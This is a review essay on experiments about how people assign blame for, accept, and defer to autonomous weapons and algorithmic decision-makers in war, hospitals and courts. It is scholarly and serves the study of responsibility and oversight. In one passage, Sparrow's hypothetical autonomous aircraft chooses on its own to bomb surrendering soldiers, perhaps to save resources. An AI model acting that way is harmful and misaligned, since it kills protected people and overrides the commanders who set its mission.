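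Participants in more recent studies do not necessarily see machines as moral equals. In the 2025 driving experiments by Dong and colleagues, participants generally attributed more moral agency to the human driver than to the AI, except when both chose to save the person inside the car. In a 2025 study by Chen and Xie, participants applied much the same rules to a robot and a repairman. But the robot in the story was already in charge, so this result does not show that the aversion Bigman and Gray measured has faded.

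### Whether acceptance and blame rise together

The evidence that seeming more human increases blame for a machine is better than the evidence that it increases acceptance. In two experiments, Dawtry and Callan increased blame by changing only a label. The evidence on acceptance comes mainly from correlations and from results involving a human colonel. When researchers tried to make a machine itself more human, with an expressive voice or a human-like face, people found it no more acceptable and sometimes judged its decisions more harshly.

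Agency is the capacity most likely to increase both acceptance of a machine and blame for it. Bigman and Gray found that the colonel with more agency was more acceptable, but they did not study blame. Dawtry and Callan found that robots with more agency got more blame, but they did not report whether people would have allowed either robot to carry a gun. To find out whether the same change in a machine increases both, researchers would have to vary its apparent agency and ask the same participants whether they would permit its use before an accident and how much they blame it afterward.

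Dong and colleagues suggest the opposite link, that people condemn an AI more strongly because it seems to lack moral agency and can only do what its programmers told it to do. This could still be compatible with Dawtry and Callan's results. People may be harsh on an AI because they think a human should have decided, and also hold a capable machine more responsible than a simple one. Only the first reaction would go away if a human took over the decision.

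An army is therefore unlikely to win much public approval by giving a drone a reassuring voice or a human name. Advertising the drone's intelligence and independence might make people more willing to blame it for a civilian death, but in Dawtry and Callan's experiment, participants blamed the officer who sent the robot in just as much.

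## Experiments on blame when a machine kills

In Dawtry and Callan's story about a raid, participants put most of the blame for the girl's death on the officer and the robot's operator. Sparrow's responsibility-gap argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) implies that it is sometimes unjust to blame the officer, the operator or anyone else. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented Sparrow's main example to people in three countries for *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (October 2024).

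In the example, an autonomous aircraft correctly identifies a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender, then bombs them. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that killing them would frighten other troops. If a human pilot did the same, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime.

### Sparrow's argument

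Sparrow's argument relies on the old principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Kneer and Christen illustrate it with a driver whose car loses a wheel. She is not to blame for the crash if she drove carefully, had the car checked and could not have foreseen the failure.

The programmer seems to be in a similar position. Sparrow imagines a weapon that learns from experience and revises its own reasons for acting, so it may do things in battle that nobody programmed or could have predicted. He compares blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

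The commander ordered a mission, but not an attack on these soldiers. If the weapon really chooses its own targets, the order does not determine whom the weapon kills, so the commander also lacks the control that would make blame fair.

Sparrow thinks the machine cannot be morally responsible for the deaths, even though it made the choice. He argues that only something that can properly be punished can be responsible, that punishment has to make the wrongdoer suffer, and that a machine cannot suffer. That leaves nobody to answer for the deaths, so Sparrow thinks armies must not use such weapons.

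The argument applies only to weapons whose behaviour surprises even the careful people who built and tested them, which is fewer weapons than it may seem. If a radar-hunting munition destroyed the radar at a civilian airport, investigators could probably trace the mistake to a design decision or to an officer who launched it in the wrong place.

### The reply from command responsibility

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the step about the commander, arguing that commanders do have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm and that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. For example, a general who could have grounded the aircraft had some control over whether the surrendering soldiers died, even without choosing them as a target.

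The laws of war already hold commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, under the doctrine of command responsibility, if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that, more broadly, courts have long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong. It recommends legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of the doctrines that might apply to autonomous weapons.

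Command responsibility does not fit machines perfectly, because it presupposes a subordinate who committed a crime. If Sparrow is right that a machine is not a moral agent, there was no such subordinate. A court could instead treat the weapon as a dangerous object and ask whether the officer was careless or reckless in using it. According to *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), Köhler and colleagues argue that these familiar standards cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps.

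It is hard to decide how much to blame an officer who had the weapon thoroughly tested, used it as intended and still caused a massacre. Such an officer resembles the driver who had her car checked. A defender of command responsibility can answer that a commander who launches an armed aircraft has a heavier duty than a driver, because the commander expects the aircraft to kill, while driving is not meant to hurt anyone. That seems right, but it makes commanders answerable for bad luck to a degree that most criminal law avoids.

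*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* treats autonomous weapons as the latest in a long line of weapons, from artillery to strategic bombers and long-range missiles, that have separated those who use force from those who suffer it. On this view, greater distance does not change who is responsible. The comparison leaves out the difference Sparrow cares about, which is that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, can pick a new target.

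Schieman finds a world in which nobody is accountable less frightening than one in which many people share the blame for wrongful killings by machines that act on their behalf. On this view, the problem with autonomous weapons would be that they make too many people guilty.

### Sparrow's case in three countries

Kneer and Christen recruited 398 people through websites for paid tasks in the United States, Japan and Germany. They kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers. Participants read a story, in their own language, in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Kneer and Christen randomly varied whether the pilot was Woods, "an experienced human pilot", or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

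Participants used scales from 1 to 7 to rate how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were. They rated causal responsibility before moral responsibility, which encouraged them to distinguish between the two.

Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or a machine. But they held the machine much less morally responsible than the human pilot, and held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine. The table gives the size of both differences in standard deviations.

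| Country | Participants | How much less responsible the machine was than the human pilot | How much more responsible the general was for sending the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Germans distinguished between the two pilots about twice as sharply as Americans did, but with so few participants, chance could have produced the differences between countries. People in the United States and Germany held the general clearly responsible only when he had sent the machine, while people in Japan held him responsible in both cases.

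People held the machine less responsible than Woods, but its average responsibility rating was still above the middle of the scale, both overall and in the United States and Germany separately. In Japan the average was too close to the middle to tell whether it was above or below. These participants mostly did not balk at the idea of a morally responsible machine, although Sparrow had expected that people would.

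They were also harsher on the machine than Dawtry and Callan's participants were on the armed robot, perhaps because the cause of the robot's gunfire was unclear, whereas EMEX2 dropped a bomb on men who were surrendering. Participants may have attributed malice or recklessness to EMEX2, or they may have used blaming language because it was the easiest way to describe what had happened, without believing that the machine had intentions. Kneer and Christen mention both possibilities and do not choose between them.

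In their discussion, they write that people partly excuse humans higher in the chain of command who work with a machine. But participants held the general more responsible, not less, when he had sent EMEX2. He was still held less responsible than Woods was for dropping the bomb himself, which does support that concern. Replacing Woods with a machine removed the human whom participants held most responsible, and participants shifted only part of that responsibility to the general.

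Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general and found no significant difference between the two versions. That average includes EMEX2's share, which no court can act on. The study was also too small to rule out a modest fall in the total.

The results do not directly contradict Sparrow. A machine that makes its own decisions may still be predictable, and some participants may have thought the general was careless to trust it. They could have accepted that blame requires control and still blamed the general because they believed he had enough of it. A better test would state that the general had taken every reasonable precaution, and would also ask participants to rate the programmer, which this one did not.

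### What happens to blame as autonomy increases

Kneer and Christen compared a human pilot with a fully autonomous one. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2022) gave Americans scenarios with several degrees of weapon autonomy. In each scenario, a military strike also killed civilians. As autonomy increased, people approved of the strike less and considered it less ethical, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much.

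The lack of anyone to blame therefore does not seem to be why people objected to the more autonomous strikes. This fits a later drone experiment by the same researchers, in which a promise that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not make people more willing to choose the autonomous drone. Both experiments took place before most people had used capable AI.

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found a different pattern in three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone operator less if the machine had more autonomy. More autonomy also reduced their personal trust in the operator but had little effect on how reliable they considered the system.

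If responsibility requires control, an operator with less to do should get less blame. The constant blame in the 2022 study is harder to explain this way. But its scenarios included commanders as well as operators, and Kneer and Christen's results suggest that blame can move from the person at the controls to the person who gave the order. Participants may also have thought that anyone who helps to launch a weapon is responsible for what it does, however little they do afterwards.

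*In the loop, out of sync* examines more of the people involved, though in a hospital rather than a war. Its two experiments, with a total of 780 participants, used a scenario in which an AI system called Astra wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

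In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to approve Astra's decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no further part. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two cases. Responsibility ratings for the humans involved changed significantly only when the nurse had no further part. The nurse's rating then fell by more than 1.3 standard deviations, while those of the IT staff and the board rose by more than 0.7. Astra's rating hardly changed. This suggests that participants shifted responsibility from the nurse to the people who had set up the system.

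Military policy and academic debate treat the difference between approving a decision and supervising it as very important, but these participants did not. An operator whose supervision is mostly nominal, such as one who watches dozens of drones and has two seconds to stop an attack, could therefore get as much blame as one who approved it.

The second experiment, with 520 people, varied two further conditions that some philosophers consider necessary for meaningful human control. The first is that the system responds to the reasons that the people involved would consider decisive. The second is that at least one person who understands the system is answerable for its behaviour. Whether the hospital met these conditions affected how much responsibility participants assigned to the IT staff and the board, but not to the nurse or Astra. *In the loop, out of sync* calls these effects pronounced,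 though they accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% in ratings of the board.

### Drivers, soldiers and manufacturers

McManus, Mesick and Rutchick compared harm caused by human drivers and soldiers with identical harm caused by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. Participants blamed people less when they had left the driving or fighting to a machine than when they had done it themselves. The less the humans were involved, the more participants blamed the manufacturers and the technology company's executives. Participants also put less blame on people who did not know about the programming that led to the harm.

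The similarity between cars and robot soldiers is some reason to think the results on driving apply to weapons. But a car's owner is usually also its passenger and has paid for a product that should be safe. A soldier does not choose the army's equipment, and the army may have asked for the features that caused the harm. Blaming the manufacturer is therefore more plausible for a defective car than for a weapon that worked as the army had specified.

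People can blame the driver less without being lenient towards the car. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, published in 2021, found that people blamed machines more than humans in every driving situation it tested, but could not fully explain why. Participants may have expected the machine to be better than a human, or felt less sympathy for it.

If people divide a limited amount of blame, blaming a machine more should mean blaming its human partner less. Meier and colleagues found this pattern in the last of three studies, published in June 2025. In the study's stories, a human and a machine each acted independently and contributed to the harm. Blaming one more lowered blame for the other, regardless of which was the machine.

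In Dawtry and Callan's raid scenario, however, participants blamed the more sophisticated robot more but did not clearly blame the officer or the operator less. This may be because the officer and operator commanded the robot, whereas the partners in the other study worked side by side. People may think that a supervisor's blame depends on how well they supervised, regardless of how much blame the robot deserves.

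Blame also depends heavily on whether a person thinks blaming a machine makes sense. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies of how people blame AI systems, their developers and their users. In the third, the researchers failed to change how autonomous the system seemed, so they examined participants' written reasons instead. The most important factor in whether people blamed the system was their attitude to blaming machines. In Malle's missile-strike studies, about half of those who read about an autonomous drone rejected it as a moral decision-maker. An average blame rating near the middle of the scale may therefore combine people who blame the machine a great deal with people who consider the question absurd.

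### Governments and political leaders

The weapons experiments cover pilots, operators and commanders, but not the politicians who decide to buy or use such weapons. General Smith is the closest to a political leader, since he sends the aircraft but does not fly it. If voters reason as Kneer and Christen's participants did, they might blame a president more for a massacre after authorising an autonomous weapon than after sending human pilots.

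Experiments on civilian government give conflicting results. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* reports a survey experiment with 1,098 people in China, who blamed government authorities less for administrative errors when an AI made or assisted with the decision.

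National differences could explain this, but so could the kind of mistake. Most people regard discrimination as an injustice that an authority must prevent, however it makes its decisions. An administrative error may look more like a breakdown, which an official can more easily blame on a computer. Killing surrendering soldiers seems closer to discrimination, and accidentally bombing a clinic closer to an administrative error.

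The Dutch participants held an organisation more responsible for an algorithm it had developed itself than for one developed outside, so public bodies could reduce their perceived responsibility by outsourcing development. If the same is true of weapons, a defence minister would have a political reason to buy targeting software from a contractor. The minister could still lose the next election, because voters can hold the contractor mainly responsible and still vote against the government that hired it. Researchers could test this directly by telling voters about a fatal strike, varying who had chosen the target, and asking how they would vote.

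### Filling the gap or hiding it

One reason to think that public blame fills the responsibility gap is that people held the general more responsible for sending a machine pilot than for sending a human one. Himmelreich also thinks responsibility broadly belongs with the commander. Some of the evidence also suggests that people can blame a machine without excusing anyone. In the hospital experiments, the rating of the machine, Astra, stayed about the same while those of the nurse, the IT staff and the board changed. Similarly, an inquiry could condemn a weapon's software and still recommend that the officer face trial.

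The philosopher John Danaher warns that people who want to punish someone for a robot's actions may choose the wrong target. They may punish a commander who took every precaution, or blame the robot and let a negligent commander go free. Manufacturers and armies could deliberately encourage people to blame the robot. Blame shifted from a human to a machine has no practical effect, because a machine cannot go to prison, compensate a family or lose an election.

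On balance, the evidence supports Danaher's warning more than complacency about blame. Participants gave the machine in Sparrow's case a substantial share of the responsibility, and they did not assign the general all the responsibility a human pilot would have had. Zwald and colleagues found less blame for operators, and Kneer and Christen also cite an experiment in which superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. But none of this shows that people would let an obviously reckless commander go free. To test that, researchers could describe the same reckless order in every version of a story and vary only whether they also ask participants to blame the machine.

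Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. Kneer and Christen believe his account of human psychology is confirmed, but they asked about responsibility, and someone can hold a general responsible without wanting him punished. Kneer and Christen also suggest that if courts repeatedly refuse to convict anyone, people may lose trust in the law or become so used to these cases that they stop demanding punishment even for real negligence.

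Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that the desire for retribution cannot justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame. If he is right, survey results cannot fill the gap Sparrow describes, however many respondents want the commander punished.

Königs accepts that autonomous machines may create such gaps but argues that concerns about them can be dispelled. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Participants in all three countries were not indifferent to the bombing, but most did not seem to see a gap, since they held the general responsible and often the machine as well.

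## What people do when they can rely on a machine

Participants in the experiments on blame judged people in stories, and holding a general responsible had no consequences for them. Other researchers have studied what people do, either by letting participants take money from someone who delegated to a machine or by observing whether participants follow a machine's advice. The results often differ from the polls. Most Americans tell pollsters that a human should make the final decision before any use of lethal force. But in one simulated drone mission, when a robot contradicted participants about whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, they changed their answer two-thirds of the time.

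### Delegating a task that affects someone else's pay

In *Rage Against the Machine* (2018), Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl gave laboratory participants a mathematical task that affected someone else's earnings and let them delegate it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports that these participants were strongly averse to delegating such a task to an algorithm. The 2018 experiment measured how much they trusted the algorithm and how useful they thought it was, but could not establish why they were averse.

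Feier and colleagues suspected that the explanation involved punishment. Between February and May 2019, they gave 149 people at a German university five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another person's pay. The agent was a fellow participant for 76 of them and, for the other 73, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The researchers drew one of the ten answers at random, and the other person earned a bonus if it was correct.

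Everyone also decided how much to raise or cut the pay of the person whose choice had affected them, by up to €4. They did this for each possible case before learning which one had occurred.

| Agent available | Outcome | Average reward for using one's own answers | Average reward for delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Good | €2.03 | €2.09 |
| Another participant | Bad | €0.73 | €0.83 |
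| Algorithm | Good | €2.38 | €2.70 |
| Algorithm | Bad | €0.85 | €1.30 |

After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to the algorithm received just under 45 cents more than people who had relied on themselves, a statistically significant difference. The 10-cent difference for those who had delegated to a person was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help decision-makers avoid punishment.

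The evidence for that is thin. One difference can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the two don't reliably differ from each other. Judging by the published figures, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Delegating to the algorithm also earned 32 cents more after a good outcome, so participants may have slightly preferred that choice whatever the outcome. "Less punishment" here means a slightly larger reward, since even people who failed gained money on average.

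This experiment also did not find the aversion seen in 2018. Fifty-six percent delegated to the algorithm and 46% to another participant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had switched to image-recognition puzzles, because people doubt that a machine can fail at mathematics, and they showed everyone how often the agent made mistakes. Under those conditions, people who thought they had done badly were more likely to delegate, whether to a person or the algorithm.

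Participants in that game gained nothing from delegating except perhaps some leniency. People seem more willing to use a machine when it can help them profit at someone else's expense. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an allocation game in which people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the recipient less. Selfish people choosing the AI is an unlikely explanation, because generous people were more likely to involve it. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism* describes 13 experiments by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development with over 8,000 people, who cheated more often when they could have an AI do it for them. They cheated most when they only had to give the AI a goal, not specific instructions.

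### Identifying aircraft with an adviser's help

Machines would advise on most decisions about weapons long before anyone delegated those decisions completely. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested who takes such advice by surveying 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. The June 2023 preprint gives no fieldwork dates, so it is unclear whether respondents answered before or after ChatGPT appeared.

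Respondents learned to distinguish their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's and practised five times with feedback. In ten more rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

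The researchers expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. The prediction about people who know a little is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. To test this, they scored each respondent's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, familiarity with the subject, and experience of programming and of using AI. In their model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice is 20% at the lowest score, peaks at 25%, and falls to 16% at the highest.

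The data support the rise better than the fall, because the right-hand side of the curve depends on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, and nobody scored above 0.86. The 16% appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1. At 0.86, the model predicts about 19%, close to the figure for people with no background.

Changing an answer also doesn't always mean relying on the machine too much, because some of the changes were improvements. On average, respondents got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so most had little to lose by accepting a suggestion. Among people who did badly in practice, those with more background in AI were better at accepting the machine's corrections and rejecting its mistakes.

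Respondents in the experiment followed a fully trained human more often than a fully trained algorithm, but among advisers still in training, they followed the algorithm more often. The experiment therefore does not show a general aversion to machines. Respondents who trusted AI least were the least likely to take its advice, so stated trust in AI was somewhat related to behavior.

### Simulated decisions to kill

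*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied simulated decisions to kill. Participants played a drone operator after being reminded that their mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images in quick succession, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been an enemy or a civilian. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion. They then answered again and either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot described itself as fallible, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

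| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot disagreed in only half the rounds, so the loss of accuracy over the whole mission was about half that shown in the table, or roughly 9 and 12 percentage points. Making the robot more human-like had little effect. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot had no more influence than one on a screen. Online, people deferred to a talking humanoid in 68% of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed text in 65%.

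Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The advice was in fact worthless, but participants could not discover this because they never learned whether an answer had been right. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, which gave them good reason to give way, especially when unsure. In the laboratory, people who gave way had started out less confident than those who stood firm (49 out of 100, against 66). Those who gave way wrongly assumed that the robot was competent, even though it told them it could be wrong. The researchers stress that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

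Every adviser in these two experiments was a robot, so the experiments cannot show whether people defer to machines more than to other people. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) makes that comparison with 62 American military cadets, who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing only soldiers to sacrificing only civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant more civilian deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

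Some cadets in the robot group objected to the adviser itself. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. The robot group as a whole was still about as easy to influence as the group with a human adviser, though the study was too small to be sure. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff likewise found that AI advice affected people's choices in moral dilemmas about as much as human advice did.

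The cadets' second change is harder to interpret, because the advice to protect civilians always came last. Most cadets had initially leaned towards protecting civilians, and 16 of the 30 who had changed their minds returned to exactly where they had started. Advice that conflicts with a person's values may therefore have only a temporary effect, but an operator could still do something irreversible in that time, such as firing a missile.

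Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy also studied cadets in the role of drone operators. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage, either alone, with an AI that tended to be aggressive, or with one that tended to be cautious. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, though an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in the difficult cases.

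The team then tested 36 cadets and officers under time pressure, giving them either 15 or 4 seconds to decide (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*). Participants still felt largely responsible when they had AI, rating their own responsibility at 69 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75 without it. The researchers had expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI, but the only effect they report on the number of attacks came from the type of situation. Participants may still have followed the AI's advice, because the total could have stayed the same if they followed it both when it favoured attacking and when it did not.

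### When trainee officers ignored the machine

Experiments for the Australian Army had a different result. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds through the sight of a remote-controlled gun, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each clip showed a stranger carrying either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

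The labels made no significant difference. In the first round, trainees decided correctly 79% of the time with accurate labels, 76% with wrong ones and 78% with none. The researchers then darkened and blurred the clips for a second group, expecting that group to need more help. Accuracy fell, but the labels still had no significant effect. The second group had only 27 people, so the experiment could have missed an effect of ten percentage points.

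Trainees still made dangerous mistakes when they ignored the software. In one of the two series of clips, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera, and trainees usually shot the person holding it. The researchers' model gives only about a one-in-three chance of a correct decision in that situation when the footage is clear, and an accurate label barely improves it. The paper also concludes that trainees were hesitant to fire, which is hard to reconcile with those estimates.

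Several differences may explain why the Australians resisted advice when Holbrook's participants did not. The researchers had warned the Australians that labels could be wrong, and Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, think this may have led some to disregard the labels altogether. But Holbrook's robot had also told participants that it could be wrong. It probably mattered more that the Australians could check the labels, because the stranger stayed on the screen while they decided. Many said they stopped trusting the software after catching its first mistake. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image. Military training may have helped the Australians too, although advice still influenced the American and Belgian cadets.

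### Opposing machine decisions and following machine advice

People can consistently take a machine's advice while opposing its right to decide. In Bigman and Gray's survey about a child's surgery, most people wanted a doctor to decide with a computer's advice. Respondents to a poll about autonomous weapons judge who should have authority over life and death. An operator with only seconds to act has a narrower judgment to make, whether the machine or their own eyesight is more likely to be right.

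People can also think a machine is competent without regarding it as a moral agent. In an experiment on rescue and military decisions (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023, *Who is controlling whom?*), participants trusted an AI's expertise more than a human expert's but considered the AI less morally responsible. Someone who holds both views could sincerely demand that a human make the decision, yet follow the machine's suggestion when making it themselves.

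People's willingness to rely on a machine probably also depends on which human they compare it with. Poll respondents may imagine it replacing a trained officer who knows what to do. In the simulations, it would replace the participants' own judgment, and they are often unsure. That would explain why self-doubt made people more willing to delegate puzzles in Germany and to take a robot's advice about targets in the United States.

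Still, none of these researchers asked people whether they opposed autonomous weapons and then watched the same people use machine advice. The contrast is between different groups answering different questions. Those who deferred to the machine may have been mostly people who didn't object to autonomous weapons, though this is unlikely given how large the majorities against such weapons are.

### Human approval as a safeguard

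Requiring a person to approve each attack can prevent a machine's mistakes only if the person notices them and acts on them. Both steps can fail. In an experiment reported by Christen and colleagues, participants watched the start of simulated moon landings and predicted whether each would succeed. They were right 68% of the time when a human was flying and 58% when an AI was, and they did not realise that they were worse at judging the AI. A reviewer who gives way in two-thirds of disagreements, as Holbrook's online participants did, would stop only about a third of the mistakes they noticed.

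Reviewers may also lose the independent judgment that makes them useful. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they no longer had access to it.

Christen and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that a person decides first and the AI objects only if the decision looks like an error. This would not guarantee independent judgment. Participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments committed to an answer before they heard the machine's, and many then abandoned their own. Holbrook and colleagues propose requiring a pause for thought before any advice appears, or giving advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in a study about planning healthy meals, where the stakes are much lower than in a missile strike.

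Real operators could do better or worse than these volunteers. They have more training and may face a court martial, but they also get tired, work under orders and may see a system give good advice hundreds of times before it fails. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents in 2003 in which identification failures by the Patriot missile system contributed to three deaths. People were operating the system, but established practice was to defer to its automated settings.

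The Australian results suggest that an operator who has a clear view, enough time and experience of the software's mistakes can still judge independently of it. An army could test its operators by planting errors in exercises and counting how many they stop. It would also need to count how often they overrule the machine when it is right, because the person holding the camera would have been safer if the trainees had believed an accurate label.

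## Studies of machines that decide for courts, hospitals and public offices

Many of the Australian trainees stopped trusting image-recognition software after catching its first mistake. Psychologists had seen the same reaction a decade earlier in people forecasting for money, and named it algorithm aversion. If people also react this way to machines that decide on bail, medical treatment or daycare places, some opposition to autonomous weapons may come from a general distrust of machines that make mistakes, more than from concerns about war.

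### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

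Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* could lose money by choosing the worse forecaster, so their choices reflected more than a polite preference for people. The result is also a reason for caution about the drone experiments, because participants in those read error rates but never saw a drone kill the wrong person. An army might win public support with good statistics and then lose it after the first filmed mistake.

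Giving people a little control over an algorithm can reduce their aversion to it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same three researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

Other researchers have found that people sometimes prefer algorithms. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, cite two articles from 2019 as evidence that people may consider computers better than human experts at objective tasks. In one, Logg, Minson and Moore called the preference "algorithm appreciation". In the other, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann argued that aversion to algorithms depends on the task, and increased trust in algorithms by emphasising a task's quantitative side. The way a task is described can therefore affect how suitable it seems for a machine.

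### Human and algorithmic judges

If aversion depends on the task, people should object more to an algorithm that weighs a criminal's guilt than to one that inspects a camera. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this in September 2020, before most people had used capable AI. They had 1,710 Americans each read one of three cases about a 25-year-old named John Smith. He wants either a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, or a lighter sentence for a bank robbery in which the frightened teller died of a heart attack.

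The decision goes against John in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate. At a hearing before the algorithm, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the algorithm evaluates his credibility and emotions. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the bail case with 5,086 people.

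| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness rating (1–7), three cases, 2020 | Effect on fairness rating (1–7), bail only, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the first experiment, the algorithm's disadvantage was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. This order fits Castelo's argument, but the differences between the three figures could easily be due to chance. The kind of case affected the ratings more than the kind of judge did. Even with a human arbitrator, participants rated the refund procedure at least a point less fair than the other two, perhaps because they thought John deserved his money back.

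A hearing raised fairness ratings about as much for the algorithm as for the human judge. In the larger experiment, participants rated an algorithm that offered both a hearing and clear reasoning about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

The comparison favors the algorithm, because a human judge who also held a hearing and reasoned clearly would again be rated higher. The offsetting effect is more relevant where people currently get neither a hearing nor clear reasoning, for example when an overworked office rejects claims on paper. Defendants who already have a hearing would gain much less.

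Chen and colleagues also estimated which beliefs accounted for the gap in the bail case. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy explained 29% of it and doubts about its thoroughness 27%. The belief that it did not understand John's perspective explained 12%, and the belief that he had less chance to make his case explained 2%. Most of the objection therefore seems to depend on the first two doubts, and could weaken if people came to see algorithms as accurate and thorough.

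About 30% of the gap remains unexplained, which leaves room for a non-contingent objection. The estimates also depend on an assumption that the researchers say they cannot verify. Participants had just read that the robot judge was very accurate, so those who rated it as inaccurate may have done so because they disliked the idea of a robot judge.

### Judges who review a recommendation

In American criminal courts, programs mostly advise judges, so a choice between a human and a machine is somewhat artificial. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, added a third option, in which a judge consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. This arrangement eliminated the fairness gap, even when the judge barely scrutinised the recommendation.

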